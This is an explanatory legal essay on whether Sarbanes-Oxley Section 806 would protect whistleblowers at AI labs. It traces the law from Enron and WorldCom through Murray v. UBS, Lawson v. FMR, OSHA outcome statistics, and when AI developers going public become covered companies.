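# Sarbanes-Oxley Section 806 as a model for protecting whistleblowers at AI labs

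## Enron, WorldCom and the whistleblower law of 2002

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a United States federal law, bars publicly traded companies and the firms that work for them from punishing employees who report suspected fraud. Congress passed the act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The section is in the federal criminal code, at 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, but it gives employees a civil claim, which they begin by filing a complaint with the Department of Labor. The act also imposed new disclosure duties on public companies and their officers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*, some observers ranked the act as the most far-reaching securities legislation since the laws that followed the crash of 1929.

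Lawmakers who worry about artificial intelligence have since become interested in the design. In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, who reshaped Section 806 in committee in 2002, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. How well Section 806 would protect people at AI labs depends a good deal on choices that senators made in the spring of 2002, with Enron in mind.

### Sherron Watkins at Enron

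Watkins was an accountant who had spent eight years at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and had worked for Enron since 1993. In June 2001 she joined the staff of Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, to review assets that Enron might sell. She described what followed in sworn testimony to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, printed as *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002).

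Enron had hedged several of the assets with entities called the Raptors, which agreed to cover Enron's losses if the assets fell in value. But Enron's own stock backed those agreements, and as the stock fell, the Raptors could not pay. By August they owed Enron more than $700 million, and Watkins could find no outsider who would bear that loss. She testified that without the Raptors, Enron's income statement for 2000 would have shown a $500 million loss with no gain to offset it.

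She did not take this to Fastow or to Jeffrey Skilling, who ran the company, because she believed that confronting either would have been "a job terminating move". On August 14, 2001 she learned that Skilling had suddenly resigned, and she sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay. She wrote that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals". *Enron Memo Warned of Financial Troubles* (PBS NewsHour, 2002) quoted that line after congressional investigators found the letter.

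Within days she dropped her anonymity. She showed the letter to Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, and gave a version to one of Enron's in-house lawyers. On August 22 she met Lay for a little over half an hour, bringing five memos totaling seven pages. Lay promised to look into her concerns, and she asked for a transfer away from Fastow.

Watkins had asked Lay to keep the law firm Vinson & Elkins out of the inquiry because it had approved many of the deals, but Enron gave the firm the job anyway. The firm agreed not to second-guess the accounting and on October 15 found only a cosmetic problem. The next day Enron announced a $618 million quarterly loss, and within two months it was bankrupt.

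Two days after Watkins met Lay, an outside lawyer named Carl Jordan sent Enron an e-mail that became the best-known evidence for a new law. The Senate Judiciary Committee called it "shocking" in *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002) and quoted its central statement that "Texas law does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers." Jordan added that the state's supreme court had twice declined to let dismissed whistleblowers sue. The committee took the e-mail as proof that Enron had responded to a report of improper accounting by asking whether it could lawfully fire the person who made it.

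The full e-mail, which the Congressional Record printed in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002), is more mixed than the excerpt. Much of Jordan's advice was about treating Watkins well enough to stay out of court, by giving her a comparable job at comparable pay, keeping her report confidential, and telling the people she had accused not to retaliate. In the same sentence as the remark about the supreme court, Jordan warned that the court might rule differently on other facts. Jordan also pointed out that Texas did let employees sue if an employer fired them for refusing to take part in an illegal act, and that such a suit would open Enron's books to the other side. But Jordan thought that if Enron might later fire Watkins for making the report, for instance because it judged the report to be in bad faith, it should hold off on naming an officer to whom she could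 bring complaints of retaliation.

The e-mail is therefore good evidence of a gap in Texas law but rather weak evidence that Enron was about to dismiss Watkins. Her testimony is stronger evidence of this, though it is secondhand. Olson told her that Fastow wanted her fired and her computer seized. Fastow did get the computer, after Watkins had moved her files to a new one. She still had a job at Enron, in human resources, when she testified in February 2002.

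Members of the House subcommittee disagreed about whether Watkins was a whistleblower. Its chairman, James Greenwood, described her as a loyal employee who had tried to save the company, and so "not a whistleblower in the conventional sense". Cliff Stearns agreed, because she had stayed at Enron and raised the matter internally. John Dingell simply called her a whistleblower. Some evidence supports Greenwood's description. The Senate Judiciary Committee observed that Watkins did not go to the authorities until she had received a subpoena, and a document she gave Lay on October 30 was, by her own account, a proposal for handling public relations, though a truthful one. The distinction did not matter under the law that followed, because Congress protected reports to a supervisor on the same terms as reports to a federal agency.

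### Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom

Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, so looking for irregularities was her job. In 2002 her team found that the company had booked billions of dollars of ordinary operating costs as capital spending. A company subtracts an operating cost from profit at once, but spreads the cost of a capital asset over the years it uses the asset, so the misclassification made current profits look larger. Cooper raised the finding inside the company, and WorldCom disclosed the misstatement that June. *Time* magazine made her, Watkins and Coleen Rowley of the FBI its persons of the year, according to the online database LittleSis.

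Both women reported inside their companies, and no federal law of this kind protected either of them. Their cases do not establish that such a law would have changed what happened. Enron never fired Watkins, so she had no dismissal for a court to reverse. Her warning failed because Enron gave it to investigators with conflicts of interest, and a ban on retaliation does not make an employer act on a warning.

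Her testimony supports a narrower claim, that fear determined whom she told and when. She did not want to confront Skilling until she had another job, and she wrote to Lay only after Skilling had left. Credible legal protection might have led her to report sooner, even if she had never needed to file a complaint under it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee relied mostly on newspaper accounts for allegations that employers had actually retaliated. A financial adviser in the Houston office of UBS PaineWebber claimed that the firm had fired him for advising clients by e-mail to sell Enron stock. An Enron risk manager alleged that the company had cut off his access to financial information after he warned of improprieties in its partnerships. Andersen had apparently removed a partner from the Enron account for expressing reservations about its practices. These allegations were untested in the spring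 of 2002, but they are closer than Watkins's case to the harm that the law addresses.

### From the Senate bill to the statute

Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the proposal on March 12, 2002 as part of S. 2010, a broader bill on corporate fraud, with Tom Daschle, Richard Durbin and Harkin as cosponsors. Six weeks later, an amendment from Grassley made the bill's enforcement much weaker.

Leahy's original version let an employee go straight to federal court and collect double back pay, according to the Congressional Record. It barred employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. It also allowed punitive damages where the employee's report concerned a substantial risk to the "health, safety, or welfare" of shareholders or the public. On April 25 the committee adopted Grassley's amendment, which Leahy cosponsored, by unanimous consent. The amendment sent complaints to the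 Labor Department first and let employees go to court only if the department had not decided within six months. It also removed the enhanced damages and the ban on forced arbitration, and cut the time for filing from 180 days to 90.

Eight Republican senators, including Grassley, explained the reasoning in additional views attached to the committee's report. They thought the original damages could have encouraged frivolous claims, and they wanted corporate whistleblowers to have roughly what Congress had given airline employees in 2000. They also doubted the bill's premise, because Enron looked to them like a case of people breaking existing laws, which would not by itself show that the laws had gaps.

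The majority answered that insiders are often the only firsthand witnesses who can help investigators prove who knew what in a complex fraud, and that state laws protected them unevenly even though most public companies operate nationwide. In its May 6 report, the committee argued that a "corporate code of silence" discouraged people from speaking to the FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and even their own managers.

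WorldCom's disclosure came after the whistleblower section had largely been written. The protected acts and permitted recipients had been in Leahy's bill since March, and the list of prohibitions in the May report matches the enacted one. *Section-by-Section Analysis and Discussion of the Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act* (Leahy, 2002) says the final act's terms track S. 2010 "almost exactly". WorldCom could therefore have affected how fast the bill passed, but hardly how the section was worded. *From Enron to WorldCom and Beyond* (Brickey, 2003) describes "unexpected momentum" for reform as the scandals accumulated. The Senate approved the final bill 99 to 0 on July 25 (Voteview, *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*, 2002), and President Bush signed it on July 30.

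Congress later reversed part of Grassley's amendment. The law again gives employees 180 days to file and voids agreements that would force them into arbitration, according to the current text on *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from OSHA, the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints. Congress did not restore double back pay or the punitive damages for risks to public safety.

### What Section 806 prohibits

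As enacted, Section 806 applies to what lawyers call covered companies, which have registered securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d), according to the Department of Labor's copy of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002). Its ban on retaliation also applies to these companies' officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents. The Supreme Court has since read it to protect contractors' own staff, as JURIST reported in *Supreme Court extends whistleblower protection to private contractors*.

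None of them may "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, harass" an employee, or discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms and conditions of employment, because of a protected act. The law therefore also covers retaliation much less severe than dismissal. If it had existed in August 2001, a threat from Fastow to fire Watkins over her memo could have violated it even though she stayed on the payroll. Her transfer would have been much harder to challenge because she had requested it.

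Protected activity has to concern one of six kinds of suspected violation:

- mail fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1341);
- wire fraud (§ 1343), which covers schemes carried out by telephone or other electronic communication;
- bank fraud (§ 1344);
- securities fraud (§ 1348), a crime that the same act created;
- a violation of any SEC rule or regulation;
- a violation of any federal law relating to fraud against shareholders.

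For an AI lab, this list is the most restrictive part of Section 806, because every item concerns fraud or securities regulation. An engineer who believes that a model is dangerous cannot rely on it unless the company has also deceived someone about the danger in a way that amounts to fraud or breaks an SEC rule. Leahy's first draft treated risks to public safety as a reason for higher damages, but the employee still had to be reporting one of the listed violations.

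The law protects a report about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee described this as the ordinary reasonable-person standard that courts use in many areas of law. The committee considered it a strong sign of a reasonable belief if a company or an agency acted on the information, or if the information would be admissible as evidence, though neither is necessary. Leahy went further in July, saying that the threshold should include "all good faith and reasonable reporting of fraud", with no presumption against the employee unless there is specific evidence. That sentence is not in the committee's report and appeared in print only after the final vote, so it carries less weight as a guide to what Congress meant.

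Watkins's experience shows why the reasonable-belief standard matters. Rex Rogers, the in-house lawyer, asked her how she could be right when Andersen and Vinson & Elkins had both approved the structures. A law that protected only reports of proven violations would have left her exposed for as long as the experts disagreed with her, which was until the company was failing. Under a reasonable-belief standard, her training and the figures in her memos would have counted in her favor from the first day.

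The reasonable-belief test applies only to people who provide information or assist an investigation. A second clause protects employees who file, testify or otherwise take part in a proceeding about an *alleged* violation, and it does not mention reasonable belief.

The information must also go to one of three recipients: a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency; a member or committee of Congress; or a person with supervisory authority over the employee, or someone else working for the employer with authority to investigate or stop misconduct. Watkins's meeting with Lay easily fits the third category, as would a report from an internal auditor such as Cooper to the people who oversee the audit. The UBS PaineWebber adviser, one of the committee's own examples, fits any of the three much less well because he wrote to his clients.

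The list also leaves out journalists and the general public, so it doesn't cover an employee who posts what she knows. The section protects only "lawful" acts, and the Senate Judiciary Committee gave improper public disclosure of trade secrets as its example of what the word excludes. An employee who wants the public to know could tell Congress, the only listed recipient that regularly publishes what it learns. House investigators released Watkins's own memos in January 2002 after finding them among Enron's papers.

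## Murray v. UBS: what a complaint takes and what it can win

Trevor Murray's complaint fits Section 806 about as well as a complaint can. He told his supervisor, one of the recipients the statute permits, about conduct that would break an SEC rule, which is one of the violations it lists. He later won a jury verdict and a unanimous ruling from the Supreme Court. Even so, the case lasted about fourteen years, and it ended in March 2026 with a settlement shortly after a judge ordered a second trial.

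### The reports and the firing

UBS hired Murray in 2011 to write research for its clients on commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds backed by loans on hotels, offices and other business property. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. His lawyers wrote in their last appeal to the Supreme Court (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2025) that the head of the trading desk, Ken Cohen, told him to clear his articles with the traders and complained that one report was "too bearish".

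In December 2011 Murray told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that this pressure was illegal. Schumacher told him not to alienate the trading desk. When Murray raised the matter again a few weeks later, Schumacher told him to "just write what the business line wanted." Schumacher had recently given him a glowing review, but now recommended that UBS cut his position or move him to a trading-desk job that needed no certification. The desk did not want him, and UBS fired him in February 2012.

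UBS disputed most of this. At trial it argued that Murray had never been a whistleblower and had lost his job in cutbacks after a rogue trader in London lost $2 billion, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*. Its lawyers stressed that he had no e-mails or texts complaining to friends or colleagues about interference. They also asked why he had certified the reports as independent, and he answered that he had lied. Other employees who report wrongdoing they were pressured to join may likewise have to admit their own part in it on the witness stand.

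### From the Labor Department to a jury

An employee has 180 days to file with OSHA, counted from the retaliation or from the day the employee learned of it. Murray filed in August 2012, about six months after the firing, which would have been too late under the original 90-day limit. Congress had extended the limit in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad financial reform law. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the same amendments added the right to a jury trial in federal court. They also banned forced arbitration and voided any agreement, policy or condition of employment that waives an employee's rights under the section.

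OSHA first checks whether the complaint meets the basic legal requirements, then asks the employer for a written position and lets the employee respond. Investigators may interview witnesses and review documents, and they sometimes try to mediate, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey.

The procedure comes from the 2000 law for airline employees, which gives OSHA 60 days to investigate. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which can require the employer to take the employee back while the case continues. OSHA used this power to order ExxonMobil to reinstate two employees the company had suspected of leaking to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law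 judge, a Labor Department official who hears the evidence afresh. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal court of appeals.

Murray's complaint never got that far, because the department took no action on it. After 180 days he took the case to federal court, as the law allows unless the employee has caused the delay in bad faith. The district court starts from scratch rather than reviewing what OSHA did or failed to do. The case still took years to reach trial. The suit that went to trial has a 2014 docket number, and the trial began in December 2017. Another Sarbanes-Oxley case in the same courthouse, *Sharkey v. J.P. Morgan Chase & Co. et al*, had been pending for nearly nine years when Judge Denise Cote wrote an opinion in it.

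On December 21, 2017, the jury awarded Murray $903,300, less than a third of the $3 million or more he asked for. Judge Katherine Polk Failla urged both sides to settle, warning of long appeals and a possible retrial.

### What each side has to prove

The employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. If she does, the employer can still win with the same-decision defense, but it must prove that defense by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard.

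Suppose a listed company lays off every engineer who scores below 70 in an annual review. One engineer reported suspected revenue fraud, and because of the report her manager took five points off her score, leaving her at 68. The report contributed to the layoff, so she has met her burden. The company now has to show that it would have laid off an otherwise identical engineer who had reported nothing. It can't, because that engineer would have scored 73.

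If the manager had instead cut her score from 63 to 58, the company could win by producing reliable records of the original score. If the records were patchy, a jury might think it only somewhat more likely than not that she would have scored below 70 anyway, and the company would lose.

The employer's heavier burden matters because the employer usually holds the records and knows who said what in meetings, while employees rarely have direct proof of motive. Murray's jurors found that his reports had contributed to the firing and that UBS had not proved, to the high standard required, that it would have fired him anyway. His lawyers later described this as a finding that UBS would not have fired him but for the reports. That slightly overstates the verdict, since the jurors found only that UBS had failed to prove its defense.

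### Two reversals

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict on August 5, 2022. The court faulted the trial judge for not telling jurors that Murray had to prove intentional retaliation, according to *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal* (Bloomberg Tax, 2022).

On February 8, 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the official summary in Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Court took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, or ill will, and found no such requirement in the statute. An employer discriminates if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even if it bears her no ill will. As an article on JD Supra pointed out, UBS would be liable even if it had fired Murray believing he would be happier in a job without SEC rules. In the layoff example, it would not matter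 whether or why the manager resented the report.

The Court left open what "contributing factor" means, and the Second Circuit vacated the verdict again over that question on February 10, 2025, by two votes to one. Failla had told the jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. The majority in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) objected to both "tended to" and "affect." "Tended to" might lead jurors to consider whether whistleblowing tends to get people fired instead of whether it got Murray fired. And a report can "affect" a firing without helping to cause it, for example if the company consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before going ahead. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), UBS argued that the report must have had "a share in bringing about" the firing, a definition the Supreme Court had quoted.

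Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, writing of the earlier reversal, "We ought to take our lumps and apply the law as it stands". She thought the instruction reasonably told jurors that the reports had to make the firing more likely, and she had trouble imagining a reasonable juror misreading it so badly. The jurors had asked about the phrase, and Failla had told them to consider whether anyone who knew of the reports had affected the decision because of them.

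The majority's reading of the words is defensible, but the wording seems unlikely to have changed the verdict, given Failla's answer to the jurors. The ruling also left employees in New York with a harder test than employees elsewhere. Anand and colleagues counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the rejected definition, as the Labor Department does. One is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where several of the largest AI labs are based. The majority replied that none of the decisions Murray cited had considered whether the phrase was suitable for a jury.

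The difference could decide cases that rest on timing. Labor Department rules allow an employee to prove a contributing factor with evidence that, for instance, the punishment came shortly after the report. Most of the other courts agree. Murray's lawyers read the 2025 opinion as ruling out such proof in the Second Circuit.

The Supreme Court declined without comment to take the case again in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing*. A judge ordered a full retrial on February 19, 2026, but dismissed the case on March 12 because the parties had agreed to settle, according to the timeline in Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*. Both reversals were based on how the judge had explained the law to the jury, not on whether the evidence could support a verdict for Murray. A statutory definition of "contributing factor"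 would probably have prevented the second reversal.

### What an employee can recover

Section 806 entitles an employee who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole." This includes reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and special damages, which cover litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorney fees. The section does not provide double back pay or punitive damages, both of which Grassley's amendment removed, or a reward for an employee whose report exposes a fraud.

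Failla's *Judgment* (2020) awarded Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, plus interest at 3.57 percent a year from February 2012. Interest on the back pay alone would have come to roughly $237,000 by the date of the judgment. The jury gave him nothing for future earnings, and Failla denied his request for reinstatement in September 2018, more than six years after the firing.

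The largest item was $1.64 million in attorney fees, and costs added another $129,000. The fees were nearly twice the damages but only about half of what Murray's lawyers had requested. Few employees could afford a case like this without a rule that makes a losing employer pay the employee's legal fees. But the rule applies only to employees who win, and the Second Circuit's reversals took away the judgment the fees depended on. Murray's lawyers therefore worked for years without knowing whether UBS would ever have to pay them.

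Lost company stock is a harder problem, and it matters a great deal to people who take much of their pay in equity. Section 806 does not mention stock. An employee can argue that the shares she would have received if she had not been fired are part of her back pay, or that she cannot be made whole without them. She still has to prove that she would have stayed long enough to receive them, and the statute sets no date for valuing them.

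Suppose she lost 1,000 unvested shares worth $50 each when the company fired her and $200 each at judgment. Her loss could be valued at $50,000 or $200,000, and ordinary interest on the lower figure would fall far short of the difference. At a private company, the parties would also have to argue about the price, because the shares are not publicly traded. An order to deliver the shares themselves would avoid much of this dispute, if the judge were willing to make one.

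### Dodd-Frank and the report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act offers much of what Section 806 lacks. An employee who suffers retaliation can go straight to federal court, generally has at least three years to sue, and can recover double back pay. A separate program pays people whose original information leads to a successful SEC case with more than $1 million in penalties, giving them 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects.

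But these benefits go only to people who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, complained to senior management about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that he could not sue under Dodd-Frank. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", and the Court applied that definition to the ban on retaliation. Somers had relied on a clause that covers disclosures protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, including internal ones, but the Court held that the clause protects only people who meet the definition.

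Murray's reports to Schumacher would not have qualified, and neither would Sherron Watkins's meeting with Kenneth Lay. A well-advised employee therefore has a strong reason to write to the SEC before she tells her manager, or at the same time. This is bad for companies that want to hear about problems first, and it leaves the weaker remedies to employees who trusted their employer enough to report there first.

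There is some evidence that money affects who comes forward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than the SEC or the auditors did. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41 percent, against 14 percent in industries where such rewards were not available. Health care also differs from those industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, and the study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. Of the employees the study could name, 82 percent reported that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

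### How often employees win

For *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), law professor Richard Moberly examined the more than 700 Sarbanes-Oxley decisions the Labor Department made in the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at OSHA and 6.5 percent before administrative law judges. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them.

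OSHA's later figures look no better. The table adds up the Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes that OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome at OSHA | 2018–2023 | Share | 2023 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding for the employee | 9 | 1% | 2 |
| Settlement | 156 | 19% | 17 |
| Dismissal | 466 | 58% | 73 |
| Employee moved to federal court | 89 | 11% | 12 |
| Withdrawal | 83 | 10% | 10 |
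| Total | 803 | | 114 |

About one in five complaints therefore ended with something for the employee, nearly always through a settlement. The figures do not include amounts, so a settlement could be anything from a token payment to full compensation. Few people file complaints. OSHA opened 106 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal 2023, down from 155 in 2018.

Either a broken law or weak complaints could produce the 1 percent figure. Filing with OSHA is free, so it attracts some hopeless cases. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest ones, and employees with good lawyers may take their cases to court, as Murray did. The complaints left for OSHA to decide are therefore weaker than average. Even a law that worked perfectly could have a low win rate if it deterred employers from the most blatant retaliation. But a narrow statute or a careless investigation would also lead to many dismissals.

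The whistleblower laws protecting airline and trucking employees use the same burdens of proof, and over the same six years OSHA found for the employee in 2.7 percent of airline cases and 1.4 percent of trucking cases. So the low rate is not limited to securities fraud cases, and it may be partly due to how OSHA handles complaints.

Audits support this suspicion. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws from the year ending in October 2009. About 80 percent lacked at least one of eight essential steps, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. A later audit of one OSHA region found that 96 percent of investigations were incomplete and 88 percent ran past the legal time limit, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*. A dismissal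 after an incomplete investigation is poor evidence that a complaint had no merit, though these audits do not show that the employees deserved to win.

Delays may get worse. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists the equivalent of 141 full-time whistleblower staff in fiscal 2025 and 114 in 2026. Conn Maciel Carey counted 145 in 2023, and reports that OSHA opened 3,352 cases under all its whistleblower laws in 2025. If OSHA opens as many in 2026, it will have about 29 new cases per staff member, compared with 22 in 2023.

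OSHA has also proposed moving 38 of the 114 positions to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, which would take over 24 whistleblower laws. Sarbanes-Oxley is among them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns*. Those laws account for about 30 percent of complaints, so a third of the staff seems proportionate. But the new office would also enforce other civil rights laws, and its investigators would inherit open cases in the middle of a reorganization. If they fall further behind, more employees will reach the 180-day mark without a decision and will have to choose between waiting longer and paying for a lawsuit.

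## Lawson v. FMR: which workers the law covers

Murray's case depended on why UBS had fired him, but Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang first had to litigate whether Section 806 protected them. The section lists the companies and people who may not retaliate, but describes the person it protects only as "an employee", without specifying whose.

### Two employees of a private company

Lawson and Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. A mutual fund pools investors' money and sells them shares in the pool. The Fidelity funds file reports with the SEC, which makes them covered companies, but, like nearly all mutual funds, they have no employees. A management company chooses their investments and writes their SEC filings.

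Lawson worked at Fidelity for 14 years and became a senior director of finance, according to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). She objected to accounting methods that she thought overstated the cost of running the funds, which could have let the company charge fund shareholders higher fees. She alleged that the company then treated her so badly that she had to leave. Zang, a portfolio manager, alleged that the company fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft registration statement, a disclosure document for the SEC.

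Lawson resigned in September 2007 while OSHA still had her complaint, and sued in federal court in Massachusetts the next year, according to Whistleblowers Blog. Zang took his complaint to an administrative law judge before suing in the same court. Their employers, which the courts called FMR, asked the court to dismiss the suits because the companies were privately held.

The district judge refused to dismiss the case in 2010, but was uneasy about how many workers the law would then protect, and so added a requirement that is not in the statute, that the worker's report relate to fraud against shareholders. FMR got permission to appeal before trial, and in 2012 a divided First Circuit ruled in its favor. The appeals court agreed that FMR was a "contractor" of the funds and so could not retaliate against "an employee". But it read "an employee" to mean an employee of a public company, and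 the funds had no employees. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board took the opposite view a few months later in an unrelated case.

On March 4, 2014, the Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit 6–3. More than six years had passed since Lawson resigned, and no jury had considered whether anyone had retaliated against her.

### What "an employee" means

Ginsburg began with the grammar. Without its lists, the sentence provides that no contractor may discharge an employee, which most readers would take to mean the contractor's own employee. The rest of the section fits this reading, because a contractor can't normally demote another company's staff and certainly can't reinstate them with their old seniority.

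FMR argued that Congress mentioned contractors to cover consultants who fire people on a company's behalf, like George Clooney's character in the film *Up in the Air*. Ginsburg answered that a company that chose whom to fire would be liable anyway, even if a consultant delivered the news.

She also relied on the Enron scandal, for which Congress had blamed the company's outside accountants and lawyers as well as its executives. Two of the four examples of retaliation in the Senate Judiciary Committee's report involved outside firms punishing their own people, the Andersen partner and the UBS PaineWebber adviser. Under FMR's reading, the law would have protected neither of them. It would also have left out the whole mutual fund industry, in which advisers managed $14.7 trillion for nearly 94 million investors.

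The other two opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) disagreed with Ginsburg's in opposite ways. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, thought the text alone decided the case. He complained that the majority had quoted the legislative history selectively. For instance, Senator Paul Sarbanes had told the Senate that the act "applies exclusively to public companies".

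Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito, thought the text was ambiguous. On her reading, contractors appear in the list because they act for the public company, and the law stops them from retaliating against that company's employees. The headings support this reading because they refer to employees of "publicly traded companies".

Sotomayor worried mainly about how far the majority's reading would extend. The statute lists a public company's officers and employees alongside its contractors, so if it protects a contractor's own staff, it also protects anyone a Walmart employee hires at home. That employee's babysitter could bring a federal case if he was fired for suggesting that the family's teenage son had taken part in an Internet fraud. A worker at a small firm that cleans a Starbucks could also sue if the firm demoted her for reporting a fake invoice from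 another client.

Ginsburg conceded the point about grammar but doubted that such cases would arise. The Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost a decade, and FMR's side had not found one who brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. The babysitter example does seem far-fetched, but the cleaning company example is a more serious problem because the fraud has nothing to do with the contract that brings the firm under the law.

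Sotomayor had a weaker answer on mutual funds. She noted that the SEC could punish fund advisers and that the Dodd-Frank Act now protected their employees. But Dodd-Frank would not help an employee in Lawson's position who went only to her managers. Paul Somers later lost his Dodd-Frank claim against Digital Realty for this reason.

### The limits that the Court left open

The majority described two ways to narrow the ruling and adopted neither. Lawson and Zang's lawyers suggested that a "contractor" is a firm whose work for the public company lasts a significant period. Ginsburg quoted an earlier court's remark that a business doesn't come under Section 806 by buying a box of rubber bands from Wal-Mart. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, proposed that the worker's report must concern the firm's work for the public company. Ginsburg saw no need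 to choose, because both plaintiffs had reported possible harm to the funds' shareholders.

Scalia rejected the government's limit as having "no basis whatsoever in the statute's text", and he was right about the text. Congress had a model for such a limit in the airline law of 2000, from which it borrowed Section 806's procedures. That law defines a contractor as a company that performs "safety-sensitive functions" for an airline, but Congress left this definition out of Section 806 in 2002.

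Trial courts soon added limits. According to the law firm Proskauer, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled against Leo Gibney on June 11, 2014, in a case of first impression. Gibney had worked for a private consulting company, Evolution Marketing Research, and lost his job after telling his supervisor that the company was overbilling the drug maker Merck. The court held that Section 806 protects reports of fraud by a public company but not reports of fraud against one.

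The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York went further the next year in *Anthony v. Northwestern Mut. Life Ins. Co* (2015). Mary Anthony worked for Tronco Financial, a private contractor, and complained that some of its representatives were soliciting sales without the proper registration. Judge Kahn ruled that the law covers a contractor's employee only when she is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and witnesses fraud by that company.

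An article in the National Law Review called the rule in these cases "arguably overbroad". It gave the example of a private company that lies about its finances while a public company is buying it. Both the public company and its shareholders are victims of the lie.

The rule also fits awkwardly with Lawson's own claim. She accused a contractor of inflating costs that could have ended up in the fees its public clients paid, which is similar to overbilling Merck. Kahn also cited the Supreme Court as authority for the government's limit, although Ginsburg had only described it. Neither decision binds judges elsewhere, but an AI contractor facing a Section 806 claim would cite both.

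### Listed AI developers and labs going public

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, so Section 806 covers their AI staff as well as their accountants. Since 2010 it has also covered any subsidiary or affiliate whose financial information is included in a public company's consolidated statements, which combine the accounts of a corporate group. It therefore covers Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, though employees in London would also have to show that the law applies outside the United States. A public company's minority stake in a lab probably does not bring the lab under Section 806, because investors do not usually consolidate companies they do not control.

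SpaceX became a covered company in 2026. It raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) soon after merging with Elon Musk's AI company xAI (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). It began trading on Nasdaq on June 12 (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*).

Section 806 covers a company once it registers securities under section 12, which it must do before its shares can trade on an exchange, or once it has a duty to report under section 15(d). That duty starts when the registration statement for a public offering takes effect. Filing for an IPO does not by itself bring a company under Section 806.

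Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26 and noted that it could not sell the shares until the statement became effective (Anthropic, 2026). The company then raised a record $81.3 billion and was due to start trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Section 806 therefore covered its employees by the time trading began, but not on the day it filed.

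This leaves a gap when a company first describes itself to public investors. Suppose an employee tells her manager that a draft prospectus misstates the results of safety tests, and the company fires her before the registration statement takes effect. Her complaint is about the same kind of document as Zang's, but his employer already worked for public companies and hers may not. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoid the problem by using the term "issuer", which the act defines to include a company whose registration statement is still pending, but Section 806 doesn't use that term.

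If the company waited until after the listing to fire her, she would have a much better case. The law bans retaliation by covered companies, so the company's status when it fired her should matter more than its status when she complained.

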